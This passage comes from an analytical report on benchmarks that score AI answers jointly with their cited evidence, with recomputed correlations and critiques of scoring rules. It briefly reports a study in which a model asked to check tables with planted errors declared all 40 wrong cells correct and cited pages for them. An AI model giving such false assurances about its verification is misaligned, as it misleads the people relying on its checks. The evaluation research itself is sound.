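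With three components, separate scores constrain joint success even less. If a system gets each component right on 80% of the questions, it could get all three right on anywhere from 40% to 80% of them. Liu and colleagues suggest two further tests to locate the failures, one that gives the system the right papers and one that gives it the right evidence. They have released 55 questions for development and describe a larger collection of 4,978, but don't report results for any system.

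### Records with many fields

Many practical systems fill in a record for each document instead of answering one question. For the trial report, a record might contain how many people took part, how many completed the trial and a quotation supporting each number. An evaluator can check the values, the quotations and the structure, meaning whether the record has the required fields in the required format. Suppose the model enters 240 as the number who completed the trial and quotes sentence 1. The structure is valid and the quotation is genuine, but the value is wrong because sentence 9 reports eleven withdrawals.

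In *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2*, Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026) scored records that a small open model produced from 300 accident narratives. The model had to list concepts in eight categories, such as hazards and consequences, copy out supporting quotations, and state which concepts contributed to or resulted in others. The evaluators scored the concepts, quotations, structure and causal relations separately.

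They compared four prompts, which contained no worked example, one example, four fixed examples, or the four examples most similar to the narrative. No prompt was best on every score. Similar examples gave the highest concept F1 (32.27%), but fixed examples gave 31.52%, and the difference could easily be chance. Similar examples also gave a higher share of word-for-word quotations than fixed examples (59.45% against 54.02%) but fewer fully valid records (33.3% against 42.7%). The single-example prompt had the best structure and the best F1 for relations, though the latter was only 6.95%.

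The structure of a model's output affects its other scores even when evaluators report structure separately. Nanyonga and colleagues counted every concept in a narrative as missed if the program couldn't recover a record from the model's output. Without an example, the model ran into the length limit on 71% of the narratives. This probably lowered its concept F1, which was only 3.72%, because some of those outputs may not have contained a usable record.

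The model listed its quotations by category, so if it reported three hazards and two quotations, there was no way to tell which quotation went with which hazard. The answer and evidence for each concept therefore can't be scored together. A record format that attached a quotation to every value would make this possible.

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI tools on 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. The tools filled in a 17-column record for each article, including a supporting quotation and its page number. One column recorded whether the article discussed the plume substantially or only in passing. The evaluators compared the entries with a database that experts had built by hand, and a program searched for each quotation in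 the article.

| Tool | Word-for-word quotations | Correct on substantial or passing |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 100 of 100 | 35% |
| NotebookLM | 94 of 101 | 36% |
| Claude Code | 101 of 101 | 67% |

Every tool returned a record with no blank cells for each of the 102 articles. Codex's quotations were genuine and appeared on the pages it named, but it classified 66 of the 84 passing mentions as substantial. Labeling every article a passing mention would have been correct 82% of the time.

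Checking quotations does little to validate values that no single passage could establish. For example, a quotation containing "Spanish plume" shows that the article uses the term, but judging how much the article discusses the plume requires reading the whole text. All of Codex's quotations passed the check, so the check couldn't help anyone find Codex's wrong entries.

### CiteVQA

*CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied a strict joint score to 20 models that can process images. The models had to answer questions about PDF pages and, as evidence, give the coordinates of a box around the relevant paragraph, table or figure.

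Models did most of the work of building the benchmark. The researchers selected 711 English and Chinese PDFs, averaging 40.6 pages, from a collection of more than 100 million. Software divided the pages into elements such as paragraphs and tables. Gemini 3 Flash grouped related elements into packages, and models used templates to write questions that could be answered from each package.

Each question then had to pass several checks:

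- A model had to answer it correctly from the package alone.
- Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model, had to fail when it received no document. This removes questions that this model could answer from prior knowledge, although another model may know more.
- At least one element had to be crucial. The researchers hid each element in turn and called it crucial if a model could then no longer find the answer.

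The result was 1,897 questions with an average of 2.57 pieces of evidence each. About half involve one document, and the rest require the model to search several. Experts with doctoral-level training rated a sample of 200 and gave the evidence an average score of 4.91 out of 5.

Hiding elements is a sensible way to find necessary evidence, but it only shows which elements are necessary within the package. It won't reveal whether another page of the document repeats the same fact, as in the question about mudslinging.

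The joint score, Strict Attributed Accuracy, makes some allowance for that. A model judge rates the answer from 0 to 5, and separately rates how well the cited regions support it. Recall here counts only crucial elements, and a box locates one if the area they share is at least half the total area they cover. The output scores 1 if:

answer rating ≥ 4, and (support rating ≥ 4 or recall ≥ 0.6)

Otherwise it scores 0. The evidence can therefore pass through either support or agreement, and a citation to an unmarked copy can still count.

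The table gives the results for all 20 models on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Answer | Support | Recall | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 83.6 | 66.0 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 67.5 | 31.0 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 59.8 | 27.4 | 47.0 |
| Seed2.0-Pro | 81.3 | 54.9 | 28.5 | 44.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.5 | 56.6 | 18.2 | 33.7 |
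| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 35.3 | 11.3 | 22.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 69.8 | 35.0 | 11.6 | 20.2 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 74.3 | 26.8 | 6.2 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 76.5 | 24.6 | 5.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 25.0 | 7.7 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 75.6 | 25.3 | 5.3 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 72.3 | 30.5 | 6.6 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 73.6 | 19.0 | 3.9 | 14.8 |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 49.6 | 29.2 | 14.9 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.0 | 14.7 | 1.6 | 11.1 |
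| Qwen3.5-35B | 76.4 | 13.7 | 1.7 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 62.2 | 14.6 | 3.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.2 | 14.7 | 1.0 | 7.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 48.4 | 17.9 | 3.0 | 6.2 |

Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.1 Pro have almost the same answer score, but Qwen3.6-Plus has a joint score of 17.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro has 76.0. GPT-5.4 has the best answer score but ranks third on the joint score. Answer scores alone are therefore a poor guide to whether a model's citations lead to the right part of the document.

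The answer score is an average rating, while the joint score is the share of outputs that pass a cutoff, so the difference between them (28 points for GPT-5.4) isn't the share of correct answers with bad citations. A model whose answers all rated 4 would have an answer score of 80, and every answer would pass. A model with 80% fives and 20% zeros would also score 80, but a fifth of its answers would fail.

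Ma and colleagues break down the failures by type. Correct answers that cited the wrong page or the wrong element made up 34.8% to 51.7% of each model's failures. Boxes placed on the right element but fitted badly made up only 1% to 5%, and the rest were wrong answers. By this classification, imprecise boxes explain few of the failures.

One question asks for the hourly rates of two roles if a contract runs for all its optional extra years. GPT-5.4 gave all ten rates correctly but marked the wrong pricing table, which lists $145 where the answer has $170. The correct figures are in the table it should have cited, so it very likely took them from there but gave the wrong location. A reader who followed the citation would find figures that contradict the answer.

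Image resolution explains some of the differences between models. Gemini models received the PDF files directly and the GPT models received full-resolution images, while most of the open models received smaller images. When the researchers halved the number of pixels for Qwen3-VL-235B, its answer score fell from 72.3 to 66.8 and its joint score from 22.5 to 11.8. But Qwen3.6-Plus did badly even with full-resolution images, so resolution doesn't explain all of the differences.

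The size of the cited unit matters here too. Gemini 2.5 Pro's citations covered 90.3% of the pages with crucial evidence, slightly more than Gemini 3.1 Pro's 87.9%. A reader who needs only a page number might see little difference between the two models, although their joint scores are 47.0 and 76.0.

On 200 samples, the judge's average ratings were within 0.16 points of the human averages, but averages can match even if the judge and the humans disagree about individual outputs. Those disagreements matter because the joint score depends on whether each output reaches the cutoff. The judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, was also one of the models being compared.

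Ma and colleagues also found that answers tended to improve with evidence quality once evidence quality exceeded about 30 out of 100. When they gave four models only the pages with the gold evidence, answer scores rose by 2.0 to 5.3 points. Replacing several documents with the one relevant document raised answer scores by 5.0 to 13.4 points. These gains are good evidence that searching a long input causes some of the errors. They don't show that improving a model's citations would improve its answers, because the researchers changed the input, not the model's ability to cite.

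### Holding the answers fixed

A joint score can rise even if no answer changes. Chen and Li measured how much of one improvement came from claims whose answers stayed the same. They had four trained versions of DeBERTa, a small language model, label 7,890 claims from FEVEROUS using evidence from each of two existing retrieval systems, DCUF and the newer UnifEE.

The average strict score rose 9.61 percentage points, from 32.41% with DCUF to 42.02% with UnifEE. Accuracy rose much less, from 68.09% to 70.05%. To separate the two changes, Chen and Li also scored each set of answers with the other system's evidence.

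| | Scored with DCUF evidence | Scored with UnifEE evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Answers based on DCUF evidence | 32.41 | 40.33 |
| Answers based on UnifEE evidence | 32.94 | 42.02 |

In the top row, the answers stay the same, and replacing the evidence given to the scorer adds 7.92 points. Switching to the answers based on UnifEE then adds the remaining 1.69. Switching the answers first adds 0.53 points, and replacing the evidence then adds 9.08.

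The results differ because better evidence raises the score only for claims with correct answers, and the answers based on UnifEE were more often right on the claims where UnifEE improved the evidence. Neither order is the correct one, so it is best to report both results or their average, which assigns 8.50 points to the evidence. In either order, more than four-fifths of the gain remains when the answers are held fixed.

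With better evidence, the verifiers' accuracy rose by 1.96 points, much less than the 9.61-point gain alone might suggest. The effect might have been larger with other verifiers, since these were trained on evidence from DCUF but tested on evidence from UnifEE.

The gain at fixed answers also depends on how the evaluator sets up the test. In a second experiment, Chen and Li gave two language models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen and Llama, evidence in two orders, one from a keyword search and one from a model that ranks passages by relevance. On FEVEROUS, raising the evidence limit from 256 to 2,048 tokens, or pieces of words, increased the gain from the relevance ordering by 3.84 points for Qwen and 3.10 for Llama. The limit affected both the model and the scorer, because the scorer could only receive evidence that the model had received. The results on FEVER and SciFact didn't meet the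 standard the researchers had set in advance for calling the effect general.

### Recovering the association from a joint score

Chen and Li don't report a correlation between correct answers and complete evidence, but their published rates are enough to calculate one. The calculations that follow are not theirs. If A is the share of correct answers, E the share of claims with complete evidence and J the strict joint score, then:

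J = A × E + covariance

If correct answers and complete evidence were unrelated, J would simply be A × E. With DCUF evidence, A is 68.09% and E is 43.22%, so J would be 29.4%. The observed score is 32.41%, which leaves a covariance of 3.0 percentage points. The same three rates give the whole breakdown:

| | Complete evidence | Incomplete evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 32.4% | 35.7% |
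| Wrong answer | 10.8% | 21.1% |

The verifiers were right on 75.0% of claims with complete evidence and 62.8% of the others. More than half of their correct answers came with incomplete evidence. To get a correlation, divide the covariance, as a proportion, by the standard deviations of the two yes-or-no scores:

0.0298 / √(0.6809 × 0.3191 × 0.4322 × 0.5678) ≈ 0.13

That association is weak. If a reviewer could recognize incomplete evidence and rechecked every claim that had it, they would recheck 57% of the claims and find 66% of the errors. Rechecking the same number of claims at random would find 57% of the errors.

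The verifiers never chose "not enough information", so they were wrong on all 501 claims with that label. Chen and Li don't say how many of those claims had complete evidence, so their effect on the correlation is unknown. Among the other claims, the correlation could range from 0.05, if none of the 501 had complete evidence, to 0.27, if all of them did.

More fundamentally, the 0.13 correlation is between successful retrieval and correct labels on the same claims, not between citations and answers. A retrieval system found the evidence before the verifier labelled each claim, and the verifier cited nothing. A model that chose its own citations could show a stronger or weaker association.

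The same calculation works for any evaluation that reports all three rates for the same questions and scores each answer and each set of evidence as pass or fail. It doesn't work for CiteVQA, which reports averages but not the share of answers or the share of citations that passed.

For Chen and Li's other scores, the correlation is 0.15 when the verifier labelled the claims using UnifEE's evidence and the scorer checked that same evidence. It is 0.12 in each of the mixed cases, where the verifier used one system's evidence and the scorer checked the other's. The correlations may be similar partly because the two systems probably found many of the same passages. But some claims may also be easy both to label and to find evidence for, which would produce a correlation even if the verifier ignored the evidence.

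## Measuring whether better evidence goes with more accurate answers

In Chen and Li's experiments, a search system supplied the evidence. In three other studies, the models selected it themselves. One of these reports that wrong answers on some data sets come with almost no correct evidence, and the other two find a weaker and less consistent relation between the quality of the evidence and the accuracy of the answers. The results differ partly because the studies use different measures.

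### Choosing a measure

Suppose a model assesses ten trial reports. An evaluator marks each answer right or wrong and gives each set of citations an F1 score against the gold evidence. These are the invented results, sorted by F1:

| Evidence F1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |

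The simplest measure is the difference in average F1 between right and wrong answers, which is 0.30 here (0.60 for the right answers and 0.30 for the wrong ones). This difference doesn't show how much the two groups overlap. One wrong answer here has better evidence than four of the seven right ones.

A two-by-two table sorts answers by whether they are right and whether their evidence score reaches a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5, the model is right on 4 of 5 reports with good evidence and 3 of 5 with poor evidence. This comparison is close to what an auditor wants to know, but the result depends on the cutoff. At 0.75, the figures are 3 of 3 and 4 of 7.

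A correlation needs no cutoff. When one of the two scores is simply right or wrong, the formula is:

r = (mean for right answers − mean for wrong answers) × √(p(1 − p)) / s

Here p is the share of right answers and s is the standard deviation of all the evidence scores. In the example, r is 0.30 × 0.458 / 0.345, or about 0.40. If the model had been right 95% of the time, with the same two means and s, r would be 0.19. It is therefore hard to compare correlations for models of very different accuracy.

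Selective prediction keeps only the answers with the highest confidence scores and measures accuracy on those. The share of answers kept is called coverage. The evidence score can serve as the confidence score. Accuracy is 100% when the top three reports are kept, 80% for the top five, and 70% for all ten. Averaged over all ten possible coverages, accuracy is 85%, while a random order would average 70%. The 15-point gain summarizes how useful the evidence score is for sorting answers.

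*BatteryLake* (2026), a system that collects data on how batteries age, formalizes the same goal. Its extraction tool can leave fields blank, and the aim is to fill as many as possible while keeping the error rate among the filled fields below a limit. With a limit of 20%, the evaluator in the example could keep seven of the ten answers.

Selective prediction is the most practical of these measures, but only with a score that is available when the tool is in use. Nobody has gold evidence for a new trial report, so the evaluator has to sort answers by how well the cited evidence supports them. Agreement with gold evidence can still show whether better evidence goes with more accurate answers in a test set.

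### Across questions or across models

An item-level correlation compares the questions that one model answers. A system-level correlation compares the average scores of several models. These can differ completely.

Suppose model A answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and cites complete evidence for 90, with 81 questions having both a correct answer and complete evidence. It is right 90% of the time whether or not its evidence is complete. Model B answers 50 of 100 correctly and cites complete evidence for 50, with 25 having both, so it is right 50% of the time either way. Model A cites complete evidence more often and is more accurate, even though within each model an answer is equally likely to be correct with or without complete evidence.

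Pooling the 200 answers is worse, because the result looks like an item-level finding. The pooled answers are right 76% of the time with complete evidence and 57% without it, but that 19-point gap doesn't appear within either model's answers. A buyer choosing between A and B could reasonably use the system-level association, but a reviewer checking A's output couldn't use the completeness of its evidence to tell which answers are more likely to be right.

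System-level correlations also depend on which models are compared. Across the 20 models tested on CiteVQA, the published averages for answers and support correlate at about 0.61. Qwen3.6-Plus, which answers well but cites poorly, is one of the models that lower the correlation.

### Evidence scores for right and wrong answers

Elbakian and Carton measured the difference in means for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two models that their developers have since replaced several times. They took 300 random items from each of five data sets with gold evidence:

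- SciFact: does a scientific abstract support a claim, contradict it or contain no information about it?
- WikiAttack: is a Wikipedia comment a personal attack?
- MultiRC: is a proposed answer to a question about a short text true?
- Evidence Inference: did one treatment in a clinical study raise, lower or not significantly change an outcome compared with another?
- HealthFC: does a medical document support or refute a health claim, or is there not enough information?

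The model received a few worked examples, then had to quote its evidence and give a label. The table shows GPT-4's average evidence scores, with the score for right answers before the slash and the score for wrong answers after it.

| Data set | Number of answers | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 249 / 50 | 0.76 / 0.11 | 0.84 / 0.12 | 0.77 / 0.75 |
| WikiAttack | 223 / 77 | 0.85 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.18 | 0.94 / 0.92 |
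| MultiRC | 253 / 41 | 0.71 / 0.59 | 0.84 / 0.63 | 0.68 / 0.62 |
| Evidence Inference | 159 / 20 | 0.62 / 0.38 | 0.69 / 0.48 | 0.62 / 0.33 |
| HealthFC | 199 / 55 | 0.37 / 0.29 | 0.44 / 0.36 | 0.38 / 0.29 |

Elbakian and Carton conclude that label errors and evidence errors are strongly related on most of the data sets. The differences are very large on SciFact and WikiAttack, where an auditor who saw an F1 near zero would have good reason to distrust the label.

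The precision and recall behind those two results are strange, though. When GPT-4 was wrong on SciFact, it found almost as much of the gold evidence as when it was right (0.75 against 0.77), but almost none of what it quoted was gold. If these were ordinary citations, those figures would mean that it quoted roughly six times as much text as the annotators marked.

Items with no gold evidence are a more likely explanation. Annotators have nothing to mark when an abstract contains no information about a claim or a WikiAttack comment isn't an attack. If GPT-4 wrongly says that such an abstract supports the claim and quotes a sentence, its precision and F1 are 0 because no quotation can match an empty gold set. Its recall may count as 1 because it missed nothing. If GPT-4 correctly answers "no information" and quotes nothing, the usual convention gives it an F1 of 1.

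That convention ties the evidence score to the answer. *Attribute or Abstain* (Buchmann, Liu and Gurevych, 2024) states the convention for the parts of its benchmark that are scored by agreement.

Elbakian and Carton don't explain how they scored items without gold evidence, so we can only infer that they used a similar rule. They excluded outputs with no valid quotation, but this removed only one SciFact item, so the averages must include the correct "no information" answers with nothing to quote. GPT-4's scores also fit such a rule. If 30 of its 50 wrong SciFact answers had no gold evidence, the other 20 would average about 0.38 for recall, 0.30 for precision and 0.28 for F1, which are unremarkable. Gemini's results fit less well, since its precision for wrong SciFact answers was 0.45.

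If the inference is right, much of the SciFact gap comes from counting one mistake twice. Quoting evidence where none exists is an error, but in these data it is nearly the same error as choosing the wrong label. An auditor also couldn't use the score without knowing that the gold set is empty, and anyone who knew that would already know the correct label. Some of the gap could still be genuine, and recalculating it using only claims with gold evidence would show how much.

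The other three data sets show smaller differences in F1: 0.24 on Evidence Inference, 0.12 on MultiRC and 0.08 on HealthFC. The HealthFC difference isn't statistically significant. The Evidence Inference result is based on only 20 wrong answers, because GPT-4 failed to produce a valid quotation for 121 of the 300 items.

Some of Gemini's published F1 scores can't be right. F1 can't exceed the ordinary average of precision and recall, whether for one answer or averaged over many. For right answers on Evidence Inference, Gemini's precision is 0.63 and its recall 0.61, yet its F1 is 0.83. For wrong answers, precision is 0.39, recall 0.41 and F1 0.81. The F1 scores on HealthFC have the same problem, as does the one for wrong answers on MultiRC.

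Elbakian and Carton infer from the nearly equal F1 scores that Gemini found the right evidence on Evidence Inference but had trouble interpreting it. But Gemini's precision was 0.24 higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and its recall was 0.20 higher. These differences are about as large as GPT-4's.

The missing quotations also make another result harder to interpret. GPT-4's accuracy on Evidence Inference appeared to rise from 80.9% to 88.8% when it had to quote evidence before answering. The second figure is 159 right answers out of 179, so it leaves out the 121 items without a valid quotation. If GPT-4 was right on 69% of those, asking for evidence made no difference to its overall accuracy. A model may well be more likely to answer wrongly when it can't quote the document properly, in which case a failed quotation is a useful warning.

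### Supplying and removing the gold evidence

Elbakian and Carton also changed what evidence the model received. They pointed out the annotators' passages alongside the document, supplied those passages alone, or deleted them from the document. The model then gave only a label. These are GPT-4's accuracies:

| Data set | Document | Document with gold evidence pointed out | Gold evidence alone | Gold evidence removed |
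|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 84.3% | 94.7% | 90.7% | 63.3% |
| WikiAttack | 77.7% | 81.3% | 91.7% | 53.3% |
| MultiRC | 89.3% | 88.7% | 82.7% | 66.3% |
| Evidence Inference | 80.9% | 90.7% | 92.0% | 72.1% |
| HealthFC | 73.3% | 94.7% | 85.0% | 67.7% |

Pointing out the evidence helped on every data set except MultiRC. But on SciFact and WikiAttack, the prompt may have revealed the answer, because the model can infer from an empty space for gold evidence that the abstract has no information or that the comment isn't an attack. This would explain why GPT-4 did better on WikiAttack without the comment than with it. Evidence Inference has no label for missing information, so its gain of almost ten points is more convincing.

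The drops after removal also need careful interpretation, because deleting text can change the right answer. Without the insult, a comment may no longer be an attack, but the evaluator still marks "not an attack" as wrong. Annotators chose the deleted passages, so these results help show whether the gold evidence matters for accuracy, but not whether GPT-4's own citations do.

On HealthFC, 40 of GPT-4's 55 wrong answers had low recall and became right when the researchers supplied the gold evidence, so missing evidence is a good explanation for those errors. Yet HealthFC has the smallest F1 difference of the five data sets, because GPT-4 also missed most of the gold evidence when it answered correctly.

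GPT-4 had low recall on 150 HealthFC items. On 103 of them, it gave the right label even after the researchers deleted the gold evidence. Elbakian and Carton take this to mean that the documents contained other usable evidence. Documents often repeat information, but many health claims are common knowledge, so GPT-4 could also have answered some of them from its training.

In 30 of the 50 errors on SciFact, the model's evidence had high recall, and its answer became correct when the researchers supplied the gold evidence. Elbakian and Carton attribute such errors to "confounding evidence", meaning that the model found the right passages but extra ones misled it. But if most of these claims had no gold evidence, there were no right passages to find. In that case, the high recall came from the scoring rule, and the empty evidence in the new prompt revealed the label.

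### Sorting answers by support

Buchmann and colleagues used a method that doesn't need gold evidence. They tested five models on six long-document tasks, using an automatic judge to decide whether the evidence supported each answer. For tasks with fixed labels, they first turned the label into a sentence, such as a statement that one treatment significantly increased an outcome compared with another. They then applied selective prediction, sorting the answers by support and comparing the accuracy under this order with the accuracy under a random order.

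They did this both for evidence the model cited while answering and for evidence a search program found afterwards, using the question and the finished answer. The table gives this report's own averages of their published gains across the five models, in points on a 100-point scale.

| Data set | Gold passages per question | Gain with the model's citations | Gain with passages found afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
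| ContractNLI (statements about contracts) | 1.5 | 16.6 | 18.4 |
| Evidence Inference | 1.1 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Natural Questions (search queries) | 1.0 | 8.8 | 15.2 |
| Wice (claims from Wikipedia) | 3.7 | 7.4 | 9.0 |
| QASPER (questions about research papers) | 1.7 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| GovReport (summaries of reports) | none marked | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Support was a useful guide to accuracy on the first three data sets, a modest one on Wice and nearly useless on the last two. Results varied a lot between models. On ContractNLI, for example, the gain with the model's citations ranged from 8 points for Flan-T5, a small model trained for these tasks, to 25 for GPT-3.5.

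On average, passages found after the model answered predicted accuracy at least as well as passages the model cited, so the association doesn't depend on the model choosing its own evidence. This is because the document usually contains nothing that supports a wrong answer, regardless of who searches it. The support score therefore partly reflects the judge's own assessment of whether the answer is correct, made after seeing some relevant text.

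For the same reason, sorting by support catches some answers to unanswerable questions. On Natural Questions, Wice and ContractNLI, Buchmann and colleagues found that better-supported answers came less often from items without sufficient evidence. This resembles the SciFact problem, since missing evidence and wrong answers occur together. But here the judge compares actual text with an actual statement, so a reviewer could use the score without knowing the correct label. Part of the gain still comes from recognizing that the document has no answer, and sorting may work less well among questions that do have one.

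Buchmann and colleagues read the 50 QASPER answers from GPT-3.5 with the lowest support scores to find out why sorting failed there. The evidence was insufficient in 46 cases, so the judge wasn't the main problem. But the answers were often right, with an average score of 66 out of 100, so discarding them would have thrown out many good ones. GPT-3.5 averaged 51 across all of QASPER, although that figure includes questions with no answer.

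On Wice, the evidence was insufficient in 39 of the 50 lowest-scored cases. In another 8, the judge failed to recognize evidence for claims that were only partly supported.

They attribute the pattern to complexity. Natural Questions, ContractNLI and Evidence Inference mostly concern single facts, while QASPER and Wice answers often combine several, and models leave out some of the evidence. This is plausible, but the number of gold passages doesn't predict well where sorting works. ContractNLI and QASPER have nearly the same number per question but are near opposite ends of the table. QASPER's answers are also free text, and scoring them by matching words adds noise that fixed labels don't have.

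At the system level, however, answer and evidence quality on QASPER had a correlation of 0.93, across ten pairs of average scores from five models each run in two ways. Longchat, a small open model, scored 21 for answers and 6 for evidence in one run, while GPT-4 scored 68 and 76. But sorting QASPER answers by support gained no model more than 6 points, so the high system-level correlation does not mean that support is a good guide to which answers to trust. GovReport, at 0.36, was the only data set without a strong system-level correlation.

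### Choosing the best-supported of several answers

A developer can also have a model answer the same question several times and keep the answer with the best evidence, a method called reranking. Because the candidates all answer the same question, differences in difficulty between questions can't explain any gain in accuracy. A good result from sorting doesn't guarantee a good result from reranking, because support might separate easy questions from hard ones without separating good and bad answers to the same question.

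Early results conflict on whether reranking by support improves answers. According to Buchmann and colleagues, Bohnet and colleagues (2022) found an improvement on Natural Questions, while Gao and colleagues found none on their ALCE benchmark. Neither group analysed the reasons for its result. Buchmann and colleagues again suggest that complexity explains the difference, since ALCE requires longer answers that combine more facts.

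Reranking also makes flaws in the support score matter more, because it always picks the answer the judge scores highest. It could select candidates that stay close to a source over ones that answer the question properly, much as copied search results scored well on ALCE's citation metrics.

### Low overlap and "blind guesses"

Huang and colleagues tested ten newer models on trial reports and compared agreement with the accuracy of the risk label. In every model, the average Jaccard overlap was higher for right answers than for wrong ones, by between 0.09 (Gemini 3 Flash) and 0.24 (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Wrong answers still had an average overlap between 0.42 and 0.52, so an answer with moderate overlap could easily be right or wrong.

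They also divided answers at a Jaccard of 0.8 and defined two rates:

- Blind Guess Rate: the share of all answers that are right but have an overlap below 0.8.
- Reasoning Failure Rate: among answers with an overlap of at least 0.8, the share that are wrong.

The Blind Guess Rate ranged from 31.6% to 48.3%, and the Reasoning Failure Rate from 18.6% to 40.1%. The two rates have different denominators, so they can't be added or compared directly, but they can be combined with the accuracy to rebuild the two-by-two table.

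DeepSeek V3.2's average overlap was 0.620 for right answers, 0.416 for wrong ones and 0.547 overall. If *a* is its accuracy, then 0.620*a* + 0.416(1 − *a*) = 0.547, so *a* is about 64.2%, or 673 of the 1,048 items. The Blind Guess Rate of 36.74% corresponds to 385 right answers with low overlap, which leaves 288 with high overlap. The Reasoning Failure Rate of 26.15% implies 102 wrong answers with high overlap.

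| | Jaccard of 0.8 or more | Jaccard below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Right label | 288 | 385 |
| Wrong label | 102 | 273 |

The model was right 74% of the time with high overlap and 59% with low overlap. The correlation between high overlap and correctness, both scored yes or no, is about 0.15, close to the figure for Chen and Li's verifiers. A reviewer who could identify the low-overlap answers and rechecked all of them, 63% of the total, would find 73% of the errors. For Gemini 3 Flash, the same reconstruction gives about 77% and 71%. Its association was the only one of the ten that wasn't statistically significant.

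Across the ten models, 51% to 72% of the low-overlap answers were right. Huang and colleagues take this as confirmation that models rely heavily on what they learned in training instead of on the evidence, though they acknowledge that a statistical association wouldn't prove that evidence caused an answer. A lack of association also doesn't show that a model guessed, and there are good reasons to avoid the name "blind guess".

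The 0.8 cutoff is very strict, because for a question with up to three gold sentences, only an exact match reaches it. In the trial example, a model that cited sentences 3, 7 and 8 would have cited both gold sentences and one that repeats one of them. Its Jaccard score would be 2/3, so its correct answer would count as a blind guess.

Most of the "blind guesses" overlapped with the gold evidence. For Gemini 3 Flash, the "blind guess" rate was 46.3% at a cutoff of 0.8 but only 3.1% at 0.1, so more than nine in ten of its "blind guesses" had an overlap of at least 0.1. Raising the cutoff can only move more right answers into the "blind guess" group, because the answers and citations stay the same. The rise therefore doesn't support Huang and colleagues' interpretation that models depend more on prior knowledge when they lack evidence.

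People would often fail this test too. In *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?* (2025), two annotators marked evidence for the same claims, and their average word-level F1 was 0.48, even after a matching step designed not to penalize them for marking different amounts of text. For a single answer, an F1 of 0.48 is equivalent to a Jaccard of 0.32. Few evaluators would conclude from such a score that the second annotator was guessing blindly. Agreement on trial reports may be higher, because whole sentences are coarser units than words.

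The accuracies that Huang and colleagues report for each label imply that 751 of the benchmark's 1,048 items have the label "low". A program that always answered "low" and cited nothing would therefore score 71.7%, which is higher than DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy. Some of the models' right answers may well be guesses that favour the common label, but we can't use low overlap to identify which ones.

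The Blind Guess Rate can also fall when a model gets worse. When Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3 32B retrieval tools and asked it to reason step by step, its Blind Guess Rate fell from 32.4% to 23.9%, which they present as an improvement. But its average overlap also fell, from 0.615 to 0.589, and its Reasoning Failure Rate rose from 28.3% to 30.6%. For accuracy to stay the same, the share of answers with high overlap would have had to rise from about 43% to about 57%, even though average overlap fell. More likely, some right answers with low overlap became wrong.

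"Correct with low overlap" would be a more accurate name for this group. Accuracy at low overlap is also more informative than the Blind Guess Rate, because readers can compare it directly with accuracy at high overlap.

### Extracted values

Data extraction should be a good place to measure the association, because each document has many fields, and each field can have its own value and citation. Several recent evaluations include both, and their reported results show some of the difficulties in relating the two.

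In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers planted errors in tables of extracted data and asked a model to check the tables. They swapped two columns and some of the rows, which put wrong values in 40 cells. The model reported all 40 as correct and cited page numbers for them. The presence of a citation couldn't help anyone find these errors, so an evaluator would have to check whether the cited page contained the value.

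*ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for business documents, counts a field as grounded only if both the value and its citation are correct. Evaluators shouldn't correlate this joint score with field accuracy, because a wrong value can never count as grounded. Every grounded field is therefore accurate by definition, even if the citations are random. To measure whether better citations go with more accurate values, evaluators would also have to score the citations for wrong values.

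The size of the cited unit would also affect the result. The best system in *ExtractBench* has an F1 of 84.9% when it only has to cite the right page, but 46.4% when it has to locate the exact words. With page-level scoring, many wrong values would probably have correct citations, because a model that takes a number from the wrong row of a table still cites the right page.

*DataRecycle* (2026) has a more suitable design. It gives a model a target and some text, asks for a value, a unit and an evidence sentence, and scores each against human annotations in 200 cases. Because the scores cover the same cases, they could be used to make a two-by-two table for each model, showing how often correct and incorrect answers came with correct and incorrect evidence. This would require the scores for each case, not just the averages.

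The way a study defines good evidence could hide a real association between evidence quality and accuracy. *From Unreliable to Usable* (2026) tests models that extract details from reports on cyberattacks, and measures how often the evidence a model cites appears in the source text. With a strict similarity threshold, the rate was 39.6% for GPT-6.1-Sol and 23.5% for GLM-5.3-Flash. Much of the shortfall came from models giving the standard name of an attack technique where the report described it in ordinary words. In those cases, the extracted detail could be correct even though the evidence scored poorly.

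*From Unreliable to Usable* also applies selective prediction with two confidence scores that don't involve evidence. One is the model's reported confidence, which was nearly useless because more than 97% of the ratings were between 80 and 100. The other is how often repeated runs return the same value. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash extracted the names of hacking groups, 32% of its values were correct overall, but among the 30% of values that recurred most often, 50% were correct. An evaluator should test whether evidence quality finds errors that this simpler score misses before using evidence quality to decide which fields to recheck.

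## Separating the effect of evidence from difficulty and ability

A clearly written trial report makes it easier to answer correctly and to find the evidence. A model's evidence scores and accuracy can therefore rise and fall together even if the evidence has no effect on its answers.

### Easy and hard questions

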